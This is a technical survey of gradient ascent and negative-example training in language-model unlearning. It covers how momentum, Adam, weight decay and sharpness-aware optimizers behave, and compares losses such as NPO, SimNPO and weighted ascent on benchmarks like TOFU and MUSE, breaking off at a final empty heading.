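# Optimizers Under Gradient Ascent and Negative-Example Training: Momentum, Adam, Weight Decay and Sharpness Penalties

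## What changes when training pushes probability down

Training a neural network usually means lowering a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The outputs depend on the network's weights, often billions of adjustable numbers. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient to lower the loss. The learning rate scales the step, and the optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps.

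A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It computes a raw score, or logit, for each token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 99% gives a loss of 0.01, 50% gives 0.69 and 1% gives 4.6. Lowering cross-entropy therefore raises the probability of the training text.

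Gradient ascent flips one sign. With weights $\theta$, learning rate $\eta$ and loss $L$, descent and ascent are

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L \qquad \text{and} \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla L.$$

Gradient ascent lowers the probability of chosen texts or answers, called negative examples, by raising the loss on them. Negative examples appear in three settings.

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of some training data, such as private records or copyrighted books, from a trained model. The data to remove is called the forget set, and the data on which the model's behaviour must stay the same is called the retain set. Ideally, the result would be the model produced by training on the retain set alone, but retraining usually takes too much compute. Gradient ascent on the forget set takes less, and developers often combine it with gradient descent on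 the retain set, a method called gradient difference.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. The answer that a judge did not prefer, called the rejected response, is the negative example. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and each attempt gets an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it scored than a baseline. Failed attempts have a negative advantage, and the update makes them less likely. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) treats all of this as one phenomenon, "negative learning", and argues that its theory is limited because the basic objective has no lower bound and does not specify a target.

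### Optimizers made for descent

Few people use the bare descent rule above. Common optimizers also keep a memory of past gradients, rescale the step, or use the loss at nearby weights, and each addition is based on an assumption about how descent proceeds. Below, $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$, computed on a small random batch of examples. This random sampling is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

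SGD with momentum keeps a momentum buffer $m_t$, which is a running average of past gradients up to a constant factor:

$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + \eta g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - m_t.$$

The expectation is that gradients shrink near a solution, so that the buffer empties and the weights come to rest.

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, added a second running average, of squared gradients, and divided each weight's step by its square root:

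$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}.$$

Here $v_t$ is the second-moment estimate, and the hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. The default settings are $\eta = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. Multiplying all gradients by a constant barely changes the step, and in ordinary conditions no weight moves much more than $\eta$ per step. Kingma and Ba expected the gradients near an optimum to be mostly noise, which averages out in $m_t$ but not in $v_t$, so the steps would shrink automatically. Their convergence proof assumes that the gradients are bounded and that the distance between the weights at any two steps is bounded.

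AdamW adds weight decay, a slight shrinking of all weights towards zero at each step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that the older practice of adding a penalty on large weights to the loss goes wrong under Adam. The penalty's gradient passes through the same division as everything else, so weights with large gradients shrink less than they should. They took the decay out of the gradient. In the form now in general use, which *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives with a typical $\lambda$ of 0.01, the rule is

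$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta \lambda \theta_{t-1} - \eta \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}.$$

This assumes that the loss has a minimum, near which weight decay can favour small weights over large ones that fit about as well.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) computes two gradients per step. It uses the first to move a distance $\rho$ to a nearby point where the loss is worse, takes the second gradient there, and applies that one to the original weights:

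$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta \nabla L\left(\theta_{t-1} + \rho \frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t \rVert}\right).$$

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) bases its method on the premise that models generalize better to new data when they lie in flat regions, where the loss is low all around. The method improved image classifiers, reducing one network's test error on the CIFAR-10 image set from 2.2% to 1.6%.

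To use any of these optimizers for gradient ascent, a programmer only has to negate the loss. The formulas can still be computed, and the settings usually stay the same. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026), for example, uses AdamW at the same learning rate for both the original fine-tuning and the unlearning. But the assumptions behind the formulas may not hold once the sign changes, and even a very small example gives reason to doubt them.

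### One logit, followed in both directions

A model with a single logit $z$ gives an answer the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$, and its derivative with respect to $z$ is $-(1-p)$, so the gradient has size $1-p$ whether training raises or lowers $p$.

Under descent, $p$ rises towards 1, so the gradient shrinks towards 0 and the logit changes more slowly. Momentum and Adam rely on this behaviour. Ascent instead pushes $p$ towards 0, and the gradient grows towards 1 and stays there.

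The timing can be worked out exactly. Let the steps become infinitely small and set the learning rate to one. Ascent then obeys

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -(1-p) = -\frac{1}{1+e^{z}}.$$

Multiplying out gives $(1+e^z)\,dz = -dt$, so $z + e^z$ falls by one per unit of time. It equals 103.6 at $p = 99\%$, 1 at 50%, and −4.6 at 1%. Going from 99% to 50% therefore takes about 103 time units, and going from 50% to 1% takes about 6.

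| Probability $p$ | Loss | Gradient size $1-p$ | Time elapsed under ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 92.4 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 102.6 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.90 | 105.7 |
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.99 | 108.2 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.999 | 110.5 |

The probability falls only slightly over the first 92 units, to 90%, so someone watching the run might reasonably conclude that the learning rate is too low and raise it. The probability then drops from 90% to 1% in 16 units, and each further factor of ten takes only 2.3 units. Descent follows the same path in reverse, with the fast part first and the slow part last, so this asymmetry causes no trouble in ordinary training.

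In a real model, the weights that produce the logits also support the model's other abilities. A push that stays at full strength after the model has forgotten the answer keeps changing those shared weights, and general ability can then decline quickly. The same formula also distributes the update poorly across a batch. An example whose answer has a probability of 1% pushes on its logit 99 times as hard as one at 99%, so the examples the model has already forgotten dominate the update.

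Much the same happens with more than two options. The gradient with respect to the logits is $p - e_y$, the vector of probabilities minus a vector with a one at the correct answer $y$. Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, point out that this gradient goes to zero under descent but stays bounded away from zero under ascent. They prove that if the loss goes to infinity then so do the logits, which forces either the weights or the gradients of the last layer to grow without limit. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) notes that the loss can rise either because the target's logit falls or because the logits of other options rise. Ascent does not specify which other options should gain.

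An optimizer converges when it reaches a point where the gradient is zero. In the one-logit model, the gradient approaches zero only as $p$ approaches 1, and ascent moves $p$ away from 1. The loss has no maximum in that direction, so ascent never converges. Changing the run length or learning rate only changes how far the logit moves before the run ends.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, observed the corresponding behaviour in a language model. They applied plain ascent to 5% of the authors in TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies. The match with a retrained model improved very briefly and then fell, general ability dropped to zero, and the output turned to gibberish. They named this "catastrophic collapse" and attributed it to the speed at which ascent diverges, since each step can move the model's output by a constant amount. Yin, Liu and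 colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, report that under ascent the correct token's log-probability falls ever further below that of the most likely alternative, and that general ability collapses within tens of steps.

The TOFU run improves briefly because a retrained model still gives the forgotten answers modest probability, and ascent passes through that level on its way down. Ascent then continues past it because nothing in the objective makes it stop there.

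### Objective, optimizer, overlap

Gibberish at the end of a run can have at least three causes, and they call for different repairs.

The objective itself may cause the divergence. The one-logit model diverges even without momentum, adaptive step sizes or a retain set. Cross-entropy has no maximum, regardless of the optimizer. The direct remedy is a loss whose gradient fades once an example is unlikely enough, such as negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed.

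The optimizer may add damage of its own. Momentum carries old gradients into later steps, which is a problem if training must stop at a particular point. In the example above, Adam's rescaling would turn the tiny early gradients into steps of normal size and so remove most of the slow start. These effects follow from the update rules, but few experiments have tested them. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025), which describes itself as the first systematic study of optimizer choice in language-model unlearning, appeared only after Adam had become the usual choice there. It found that cruder optimizers can make unlearning harder to undo by later tampering with the weights. This shows that the optimizer matters, but resistance to tampering is a different outcome from collapse.

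The third cause is overlap between what the model should forget and what it should keep. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) shows this most clearly for a forget set drawn at random. A model retrained without those examples would treat them like any unseen data and get most of them right. The paper proves that, for $n$ such examples, the chance that the retrained model's accuracy on them differs from its test accuracy by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $2\exp(-2n\epsilon^2)$. With 1,000 examples and a gap of five percentage points, this bound is about 1.3%. Driving accuracy on the forget set towards zero therefore moves the model away from the goal of matching the retrained model, however well the optimizer behaves.

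Their analysis of logistic regression extends the point to retain and forget sets that are merely correlated. In a simplified version, where each feature points to one label, the weight on a feature grows with how common that feature is. Suppose a feature occurs in 50% of the retained examples and 30% of the forgotten ones, and the forget set is a tenth of the data. The original model's weight then reflects a frequency of 48%, and the retrained model's reflects 50%. Gradient difference subtracts one frequency from the other, so it moves the weight toward the value for 20%. Retraining would raise the weight slightly, but gradient difference lowers it, so every step takes the model further from the retrained solution and early stopping cannot help. For other proportions, gradient difference initially moves the weight toward the retrained solution, and the early steps do help.

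The same group tested small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, comparing 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones. Most runs either did nothing or broke the model. With only ten random examples to forget, some ascent runs appeared to succeed, but finding them required choosing the learning rate and stopping time after seeing the result. Models also unlearn different examples at different speeds, so one stopping time may not suit a whole forget set. The objective was also unbounded, so these experiments do not isolate overlap as the cause. The logistic-regression result is clearer evidence, because gradient difference has a solution there and that solution is still wrong.

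### When there is almost no gradient to climb

In the extreme case of the slow start in the table, the gradient is exactly zero. This can happen in large networks, which are often overparameterized: they have enough weights to fit every training example, and many different settings of the weights do so equally well. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) proves that if a model fits its data exactly, and an exact fit minimizes the loss on each example, then the loss gradient is zero on both the forget set and the retain set. An update made from those gradients leaves the model unchanged, apart from any random noise the method adds on purpose.

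The theorem depends on an exact fit. Cross-entropy never reaches zero at finite logits, and a network that stops training after finitely many steps usually retains a little error. Ascent can start from that remaining error. Block and colleagues trained a shallow network on points from a sine curve plus some false points at a constant height, then tried to make it forget the false ones. They measured the largest gap between the network's output and the sine curve. After 10 epochs (passes through the data) of ascent, the median gap was 3.56, about the same as the 3.38 from continuing descent on the good points. After 100 epochs of ascent it was 27.7, and after 1,000 it was 1,700, compared with 1.58 after 1,000 epochs of descent.

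Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, begin from the same assumption of zero gradients and ask what happens after a small nudge. Near a perfect fit, curvature decides: how steeply each example's loss rises as the weights move away. Ignoring the noise from random batches, let $h_r$ and $h_f$ be the average curvatures of the retain and forget losses along one direction, and let $\alpha$ be the weight on forgetting. Each step of gradient difference multiplies the displacement by

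$$1 - \eta\left[(1-\alpha)h_r - \alpha h_f\right].$$

With a small learning rate, the displacement grows only if $\alpha h_f$ exceeds $(1-\alpha)h_r$. When the forget and retain sets curve the loss in the same directions, descent on the retain set largely cancels ascent on the forget set, and the model stays near its starting point. It can move away if there are directions that mainly affect the loss on the forget set. Chang and Khanna conclude that examples a model has memorized through their individual noise should be easier to remove than examples that share strong features with the rest. They prove this for a two-layer image network, and their experiments on that network agree, but it remains a prediction for large language models.

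## Choosing a loss whose push fades

Plain ascent is a problem once a model has left its starting point, because its push never weakens. The most common fix is a loss whose push fades, and the best known of these is NPO, which Zhang and colleagues proposed after seeing plain ascent collapse.

### The collapse experiment

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU, a dataset with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors. The authors are invented, so the model had no other source for these facts. They then tried to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, and the target was a model trained without them. Every run used AdamW with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, weight decay of 0.01 and batches of 32. Unlearning lasted ten epochs, which is only about 60 steps for 5% of the authors.

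They tracked two scores, forget quality and model utility. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the retrained one on the forget set. A value near 1 means the test detects no difference between the two models. They counted any value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. Model utility combines nine scores on retained authors, real authors and general facts.

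When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, forget quality under plain ascent and gradient difference peaked at the sixth step and then fell steeply. At 5% and 10%, it rose without ever reaching 0.05, then dropped to almost nothing. Plain ascent drove utility to zero, and the model's output probabilities quickly moved very far from those of the starting model. Stopping early would have limited the damage, but the best time to stop varied between cases with no visible pattern. Under NPO, forget quality rose and then stayed level.

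A utility of zero can come from a zero in just one of the score's nine parts, because the score is their harmonic mean. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) also ran the 5% task in *Simplicity Prevails* and reported each part. After plain ascent, the model still gave correct answers some probability, but it had lost the ability to write an answer, and what it wrote shared no words with the correct answers on any of the three groups of questions.

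### Linear and logarithmic divergence

Zhang and colleagues built NPO from direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss for preference pairs whose push fades as the gap between the two answers widens. They deleted the preferred answer and kept the rejected one. Let $r$ be the probability the model now gives an answer, divided by the probability the frozen starting copy gives it. The loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{b}\log\left(1 + r^{b}\right),$$

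where $b$ (papers write $\beta$) sets how sharply the push fades. The loss cannot go below zero. Its gradient is

$$\nabla L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2r^{b}}{1+r^{b}}\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Plain ascent uses the same expression without the fraction, so NPO is plain ascent with a weight on each example. The weight is 1 at the start, where $r = 1$, and tends to 0 as the answer becomes unlikely. If $b$ shrinks to zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO turns back into plain ascent.

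The one-logit model gives the effect on speed. Let $u = -\log r$ be the fall in log-probability since the start, and treat the gradient size $1-p$ as 1, which leaves out the slow start. Plain ascent then gives $du/dt = 1$, so $u$ grows linearly with time. NPO gives

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{2}{e^{bu}+1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{e^{bu}-1}{b} + u = 2t.$$

For large $t$ the exponential dominates and $u$ is roughly $\frac{1}{b}\log(2bt)$, which grows only logarithmically.

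| Probability falls by a factor of | Time under plain ascent | Time under NPO, $b = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| $10^{10}$ | 23 | 57 |
| $10^{20}$ | 46 | 518 |
| $10^{30}$ | 69 | 5,030 |

Plain ascent and NPO are almost the same over the first factor of 100. Later, another factor of $10^{10}$ takes plain ascent 23 more time units, while NPO takes about ten times as long as it has already run.

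Zhang and colleagues proved the same contrast for logistic regression, assuming that there are no more forget examples than input dimensions and that the examples barely overlap with one another. Under these assumptions, the weights move a distance proportional to the number of steps under plain ascent, and to the logarithm of that number under NPO. The logarithm grows without limit, so NPO still diverges, but it may not get far enough to matter in a run of ordinary length.

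### Short answers, long answers and SimNPO

The weight depends on the probability of the whole answer, so the same drop in per-token probability shrinks it far more for a long answer than for a short one. Take $b = 0.1$ and a one-token answer. If its probability falls from 99% to 1%, $r$ is about 0.01 and the weight is about 0.77, so NPO still pushes at about three-quarters strength. In a 50-token answer, $r$ is the product of fifty such ratios, so the weight falls to about $2 \times 10^{-10}$ if every token's probability falls from 99% to 1%. A fall from 99% to only 90% per token is enough to bring the weight down to 0.77.

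Fan and colleagues object that NPO begins as plain gradient ascent, because every answer starts with a weight of exactly 1. In their measurements, most weights were still close to 1 in the first epoch, and utility dropped more in the early epochs under NPO than under their own alternative.

They also object that NPO distributes unlearning unevenly across answers. On the 5% task, it reached a forget quality of 0.81 on the longer half of the answers and 0.58 on the shorter half. Because $r$ is relative to the starting probability, NPO also gives a strongly memorized answer a smaller weight than a weakly memorized one at the same current probability, although the strongly memorized answer has further to fall.

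A long answer starts with a larger total push because its gradient is a sum over tokens, but the push also fades sooner, so the formula alone does not determine whether long or short answers should be forgotten less well. Fan and colleagues attribute the result to long answers being easier to forget to begin with, which makes some of NPO's optimization on them unnecessary.

Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the frozen copy. It uses $q$, the geometric mean of the token probabilities in an answer of $|y|$ tokens, and its weight is

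$$\frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2q^{b}}{1+q^{b}}.$$

Dividing by $|y|$ turns the sum over tokens into an average, so suitable values of $b$ are larger here. With $b = 3.5$, the fraction on the right is 0.98 at an average token probability of 99%, 0.16 at 50%, and $2 \times 10^{-7}$ at 1%, whatever the length of the answer.

SimNPO still starts near full strength on a well-memorized answer, because the fraction begins near 1. Part of its benefit comes from dividing by length. Fan and colleagues found that setting $b$ to zero, which keeps this division but removes the fading, still improved on gradient difference. On the 5% task, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99, against 0.79 for NPO and about $4 \times 10^{-9}$ for gradient difference. Utility was 0.58, 0.57 and 0.56 respectively, so with a retain term in place, the three losses differed mainly in how closely the resulting models matched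 the retrained one.

### Reshaping the push on each token

Other losses act on single tokens. Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, replaced the logarithm with plain probabilities. If $p$ is the probability of the true token and $p^*$ that of the likeliest other token, their inverted hinge loss is $1 + p - p^*$, which stays between 0 and 2. Its gradient with respect to the logits is

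- $p\,(1 - p + p^*)$ for the true token,
- $-p^*(1 + p - p^*)$ for the runner-up,
- $p_v\,(p^* - p)$ for any other token $v$.

Training subtracts these gradients, so it lowers the true token's logit and raises the runner-up's. Plain ascent raises the logits of all the other tokens, each in proportion to its probability, which Cha and colleagues consider wasteful in a large vocabulary.

The factor $p$ makes the push on the true token fade as the token becomes unlikely. The push on the runner-up lasts longer, until its probability $p^*$ approaches 1. At $p = 1\%$ and $p^* = 60\%$, the gradient is 0.016 for the true token but −0.25 for the runner-up, so training keeps making the model more confident in one particular wrong token. This helps keep the text fluent, but a model that never saw the data might well be unsure at that point.

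A fading push can also be too weak. When Cha and colleagues trained low-rank adapters (small matrices added to frozen weights) with the inverted hinge loss, forgetting took a great many updates. They sped it up by starting the adapters from the weights that mattered most to the forget set. Garg and colleagues keep the cross-entropy loss unchanged and bound the adapters instead.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, traced excessive unlearning to the factor $\frac{1}{p}$ in $\nabla \log p = \frac{1}{p}\nabla p$, which lets already forgotten tokens dominate the update. Their weighted gradient ascent multiplies each token's term by $p^{\alpha}$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ would cancel the factor, but they used 5 or 7, which stops the push much earlier. They describe this as a form of early stopping. They also tried token-wise NPO, which computes NPO's weight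 separately for each token so that it doesn't depend on answer length.

The table uses the one-logit model to compare the size of each loss's push on the logit, starting from a probability of 99%. The SimNPO column leaves out the division by length.

| Token probability | Plain ascent | NPO, 1-token answer | NPO, 50-token answer | SimNPO | Inverted hinge | Weighted ascent, $\alpha = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
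| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 | <0.0001 | 0.0006 | 0.18 | <0.0001 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.77 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 0.02 | <0.0001 |

All of them still start slowly. For one-token answers, NPO at this setting hardly differs from plain ascent, so it is unlikely to give much protection when unlearning single names or multiple-choice letters unless $b$ is raised. The push from weighted ascent never exceeds 0.07.

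### Smoothed gradient ascent does not fade

Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, kept the push constant and added other gradients to it. They paired each forget example with several "normal" answers, either similar retained examples or harmless text that another model wrote. A smoothing rate $r$ (unrelated to NPO's ratio) divides the training signal among $K$ answers, including the forgotten one. The forgotten answer gets the coefficient $-\left(1 - \frac{K-1}{K}r\right)$ and each normal answer gets $-\frac{r}{K}$, where a negative coefficient pushes the answer down.

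With these signs, a positive rate pushes the normal answers down too. Only a negative rate trains the model toward them, and it also strengthens the ascent. For $K = 5$ and $r = -0.8$, the coefficients are −1.64 for the forgotten answer and +0.16 for each normal one. This may be why the best rates in their experiments were often negative, although the name "smoothing" suggests a small positive number.

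The coefficients stay fixed throughout training, so nothing bounds the objective, and smoothed ascent can still badly damage the model. Pang and colleagues made OPT-2.7B, an older model from Meta, forget passages from a Harry Potter book. They then measured its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on ordinary text. Perplexity was 16 before unlearning and about $10^{71}$ after plain ascent. Smoothed ascent gave 670,000 at a smoothing rate of −2, but at −0.2 perplexity was more than 50 times as high as after plain ascent. NPO left it at 20. Llama-2-7B was damaged less. Its perplexity was 9 before unlearning, 47 after plain ascent, and 11 after smoothed ascent at the best rate.

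On the smallest TOFU task, smoothed ascent improved OPT-2.7B's forget quality from 0.05 to 0.40 at the strongest negative rates, with little change in utility. Plain ascent had not collapsed there either, so this result is not evidence that smoothing prevents collapse.

### Which losses hold up

NPO, SimNPO and the inverted hinge loss remain the usual alternatives to plain ascent, and *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) introduces them as such. Their ranking depends a good deal on how they are scored.

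In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tuned eight methods on TOFU, with 27 runs each, using a model of about one billion weights. They scored removal of the forgotten facts, utility, and privacy, which measures how closely the model resembles a retrained one under attacks that try to detect training data. The combined scores below are harmonic means.

| Model | Removal | Privacy | Utility | All three combined | Removal and utility only |
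|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

With privacy included in the score, SimNPO came first and gradient difference last. Without privacy, gradient difference comes first, far ahead of the retrained model. Since the retrained model is the ideal result, that score rewards overshooting. NPO's poor privacy score deserves some caution, though, because Dorna and colleagues picked each method's settings by removal and utility alone, which favours runs that go too far. A gentler NPO run might have scored much better on privacy.

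Wang and colleagues found a similar split. In their tests on Llama-2-7B with 5% of TOFU to forget, weighted ascent kept utility at 0.64, its level before unlearning, while NPO fell to 0.53 and plain ascent to zero. Weighted ascent also left less of the forgotten text extractable than NPO did. But NPO was closer to the retrained model, with a log p-value of −10 against −16 for weighted ascent. Token-wise NPO scored −32, the same as the model before any unlearning. None of these values would count as a match with the retrained model. Wang and colleagues aimed to erase as much as possible, and for that purpose the token weights look like the better choice.

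On real text the advantage of the fading losses is smaller. The MUSE benchmark tests how well models can be made to forget BBC news articles or Harry Potter books. Fan and colleagues scored answers to questions about the news articles. On the articles to be forgotten, the original model scored 63 and the retrained model 33, while NPO scored 57, SimNPO 45 and gradient difference 31. On retained articles, gradient difference scored lowest at 28, compared with 38 for NPO, 40 for SimNPO and 54 for the retrained model. So the fading losses preserved some knowledge of the retained articles by forgetting less. The difference was clearer on the books, where retained scores were 48 for SimNPO, 24 for NPO and 0.1 for gradient difference.

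*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) probably has the fairest comparison so far. It tried about 2,400 settings across eight benchmarks and compared each method's whole trade-off between forgetting and utility, so the ranking did not depend on the choice of one checkpoint. The comparison included the paper's own method, which makes a model's internal states statistically independent of the tokens to be forgotten. That method averaged 0.95, where 1 means reaching the forgetting target with no loss of utility, and no older method averaged above 0.90.

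Their results are more favorable to plain ascent than the collapse experiment was. When the aim was only to stop the model from reciting the news articles word for word, well-tuned plain ascent reached the level of a retrained model and kept 83% of utility. When the aim was to remove the facts in the articles, the model lost at least a third of its utility in the process under every method. They also warn that NPO's utility on TOFU can exceed that of the original model, because its retain term trains on answers that reappear in the utility test.

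Of these losses, SimNPO seems the best default when answers vary in length, and weighted ascent seems best for removing as much as possible. NPO is still a large improvement on plain ascent for long answers. Smoothed ascent does not solve the problem it was designed for.

### What a fading push cannot fix

NPO, SimNPO and weighted ascent multiply the ascent gradient of each example or token by a positive number. This changes the size of each push and how the pushes add up, but not the direction of any single push. If lowering an answer's probability also damages something the model should keep, a smaller step does less of the same damage. Wang and colleagues measured this damage by comparing the gradient of each forget loss with that of the ordinary loss on retained data. Every loss they examined still harmed performance on the retained data on balance, and small harms added up over the steps.

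A retain term therefore remains necessary. In the MUSE news results that Pang and colleagues list, NPO scored 40.5 on retained articles with a retain term and zero without one, the same as plain ascent. Zhang and colleagues found that the term can also improve forgetting. When they raised its weight from 0 to 2 on the 10% task, forget quality and utility both rose, but forget quality fell as the weight went from 2 to 5. They suspect that the retained examples preserve the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts in it.

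A fading push also doesn't give training a target to stop at. NPO's loss reaches its minimum only when the answer has zero probability, and a retrained model would usually give the answer a higher probability. When the forget set is drawn at random, a retrained model gets most of the answers right, so a bounded loss still moves the model in the wrong direction, only more slowly. Adam's rescaling can also partly undo the fading, so the weight updates may not shrink as much as the gradients do.

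A model can also retain a fact to which it assigns low probability. When Dorna and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on the forget set again, many recovered the facts faster than a retrained model learned them. It is unclear whether SimNPO resists this relearning better than NPO. Fan and colleagues found that it did, but Yin and colleagues report a relearning score of 0.54 for SimNPO and 0.30 for NPO, where lower is better. In the runs by Yin and colleagues, however, SimNPO had also forgotten less before relearning began.

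Shkabrii and colleagues used a stricter test. The developers of one language model had added random noise to some of its training inputs, and the noise leaves a trace in the model's gradients that a statistical test can detect. The noise is unrelated to the meaning of the text, so a model cannot pass by giving evasive or wrong answers. The method Shkabrii and colleagues proposed made the trace undetectable while keeping 91% of utility. The best of the older methods, which included plain ascent, gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO, kept 63%.

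## Setting momentum

The momentum setting determines how long each gradient goes on moving the weights. SGD with momentum $\beta$ applies a gradient in full at its own step, then $\beta$ times as much at the next step, $\beta^2$ times as much at the one after, and so on. These contributions add up to $1/(1-\beta)$ times the original, so at the usual setting of 0.9 each gradient eventually moves the weights ten times as far as it would without momentum. Under gradient ascent, momentum can therefore speed up divergence, and forgetting continues for a while after the forget gradients stop.

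### Heavy-ball ascent on a quadratic

An unlearning run usually starts near a minimum of the training loss, where the loss is roughly quadratic. Along one direction, let $x$ be the distance from the minimum and $h$ the curvature, so the gradient is $hx$. Plain ascent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1+\eta h$ at every step. With $\eta h = 0.01$, $x$ grows by 1% per step.

SGD with momentum is also called the heavy-ball method. Its ascent version is

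$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + \eta h x_{t-1}, \qquad x_t = x_{t-1} + m_t.$$

Since $m_{t-1} = x_{t-1} - x_{t-2}$, this becomes

$$x_t = (1+\beta+\eta h)\,x_{t-1} - \beta x_{t-2}.$$

Substituting $x_t = r^t$ gives $r^2 - (1+\beta+\eta h)\,r + \beta = 0$. For $\beta = 0.9$ the roots are 1.065 and 0.845, and the larger root soon dominates. Every run in the table starts with an empty momentum buffer. The next subsection covers the table's last column.

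| Momentum $\beta$ | Growth per step | Growth over 100 steps | Further movement once gradients stop, in last-step lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.010 | 2.7 times | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.020 | 6.9 times | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.065 | 395 times | 9 |
| 0.95 | 1.082 | 1,710 times | 19 |
| 0.99 | 1.100 | 7,580 times | 99 |

Momentum similarly speeds up descent on the same curve, which is why people use it. After 100 steps, plain descent still has 37% of the distance to cover, while descent with momentum of 0.9 has less than 1%. *Behavior of Accelerated Gradient Methods Near Critical Points of Nonconvex Functions* (2017) shows that the heavy-ball method can also leave a saddle point (a point where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others) faster than plain descent, which is useful in ordinary training.

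Most of the 395-fold growth comes from momentum's larger effective learning rate. If the learning rate is cut tenfold to compensate, momentum of 0.9 gives 2.3-fold growth over 100 steps, slightly less than plain ascent. Adam's buffer averages gradients, so raising $\beta_1$ does not lengthen its steps in this way. The risk is greatest when someone adds or raises momentum in SGD without lowering the learning rate.

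The quadratic describes only the start of a run. In the one-logit model, the gradient levels off near 1, so growth becomes linear, with steps ten times as long as without momentum. Momentum doesn't change which directions grow. The larger root exceeds 1 whenever ascent outweighs descent along a direction, the same condition Chang and Khanna found without momentum.

### Coasting after a stop

If the forget gradient drops to zero just after a step of length $s$, the next steps have lengths $0.9s$, $0.81s$ and so on, which sum to $9s$. About half of this movement comes within seven steps and 90% within 22.

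Suppose a run in the one-logit model brings an answer's probability down to 10%. If the last step lowered the logit by 0.1, coasting lowers it by another 0.9 and the probability ends at 4.3%. If the last step lowered it by 0.5, the probability ends at about 0.1%.

Early stopping is safe if the run ends there, because the weights change only when the optimizer takes a step. Leftover momentum matters when training continues after the forgetting stops, as in a repair phase on retained data or a later run that loads the saved optimizer state. The simplest fix is to set the momentum buffer to zero before training continues. A bounded forget loss has a milder version of the problem, because the gradients in a full buffer are nine steps old on average, so the updates shrink later than the gradients do.

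The best direct evidence of coasting comes from a different problem. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, studied how a model picks up a preference for owls from lists of numbers that an owl-loving model wrote. Xu fine-tuned one copy of a small Qwen model on such lists and another on lists from an unbiased model, then transplanted only Adam's momentum buffer from the first copy into the second. At first this changed neither the weights nor the outputs, but as training continued on other data, the weights moved by a growing amount. Transplanting both the weights and the buffer reproduced the full effect, while transplanting the weights alone did not. SGD with momentum behaved similarly, but plain SGD stored the influence directly in the weights.

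The movement's effect on behaviour depended on the training that followed. Across three specially built continuations, the same stored difference weakened the owl preference in one, left it almost unchanged in another and strengthened it in the third. So coasting will move the weights, but later retain steps might cancel the harm or add to it.

### One buffer for two losses

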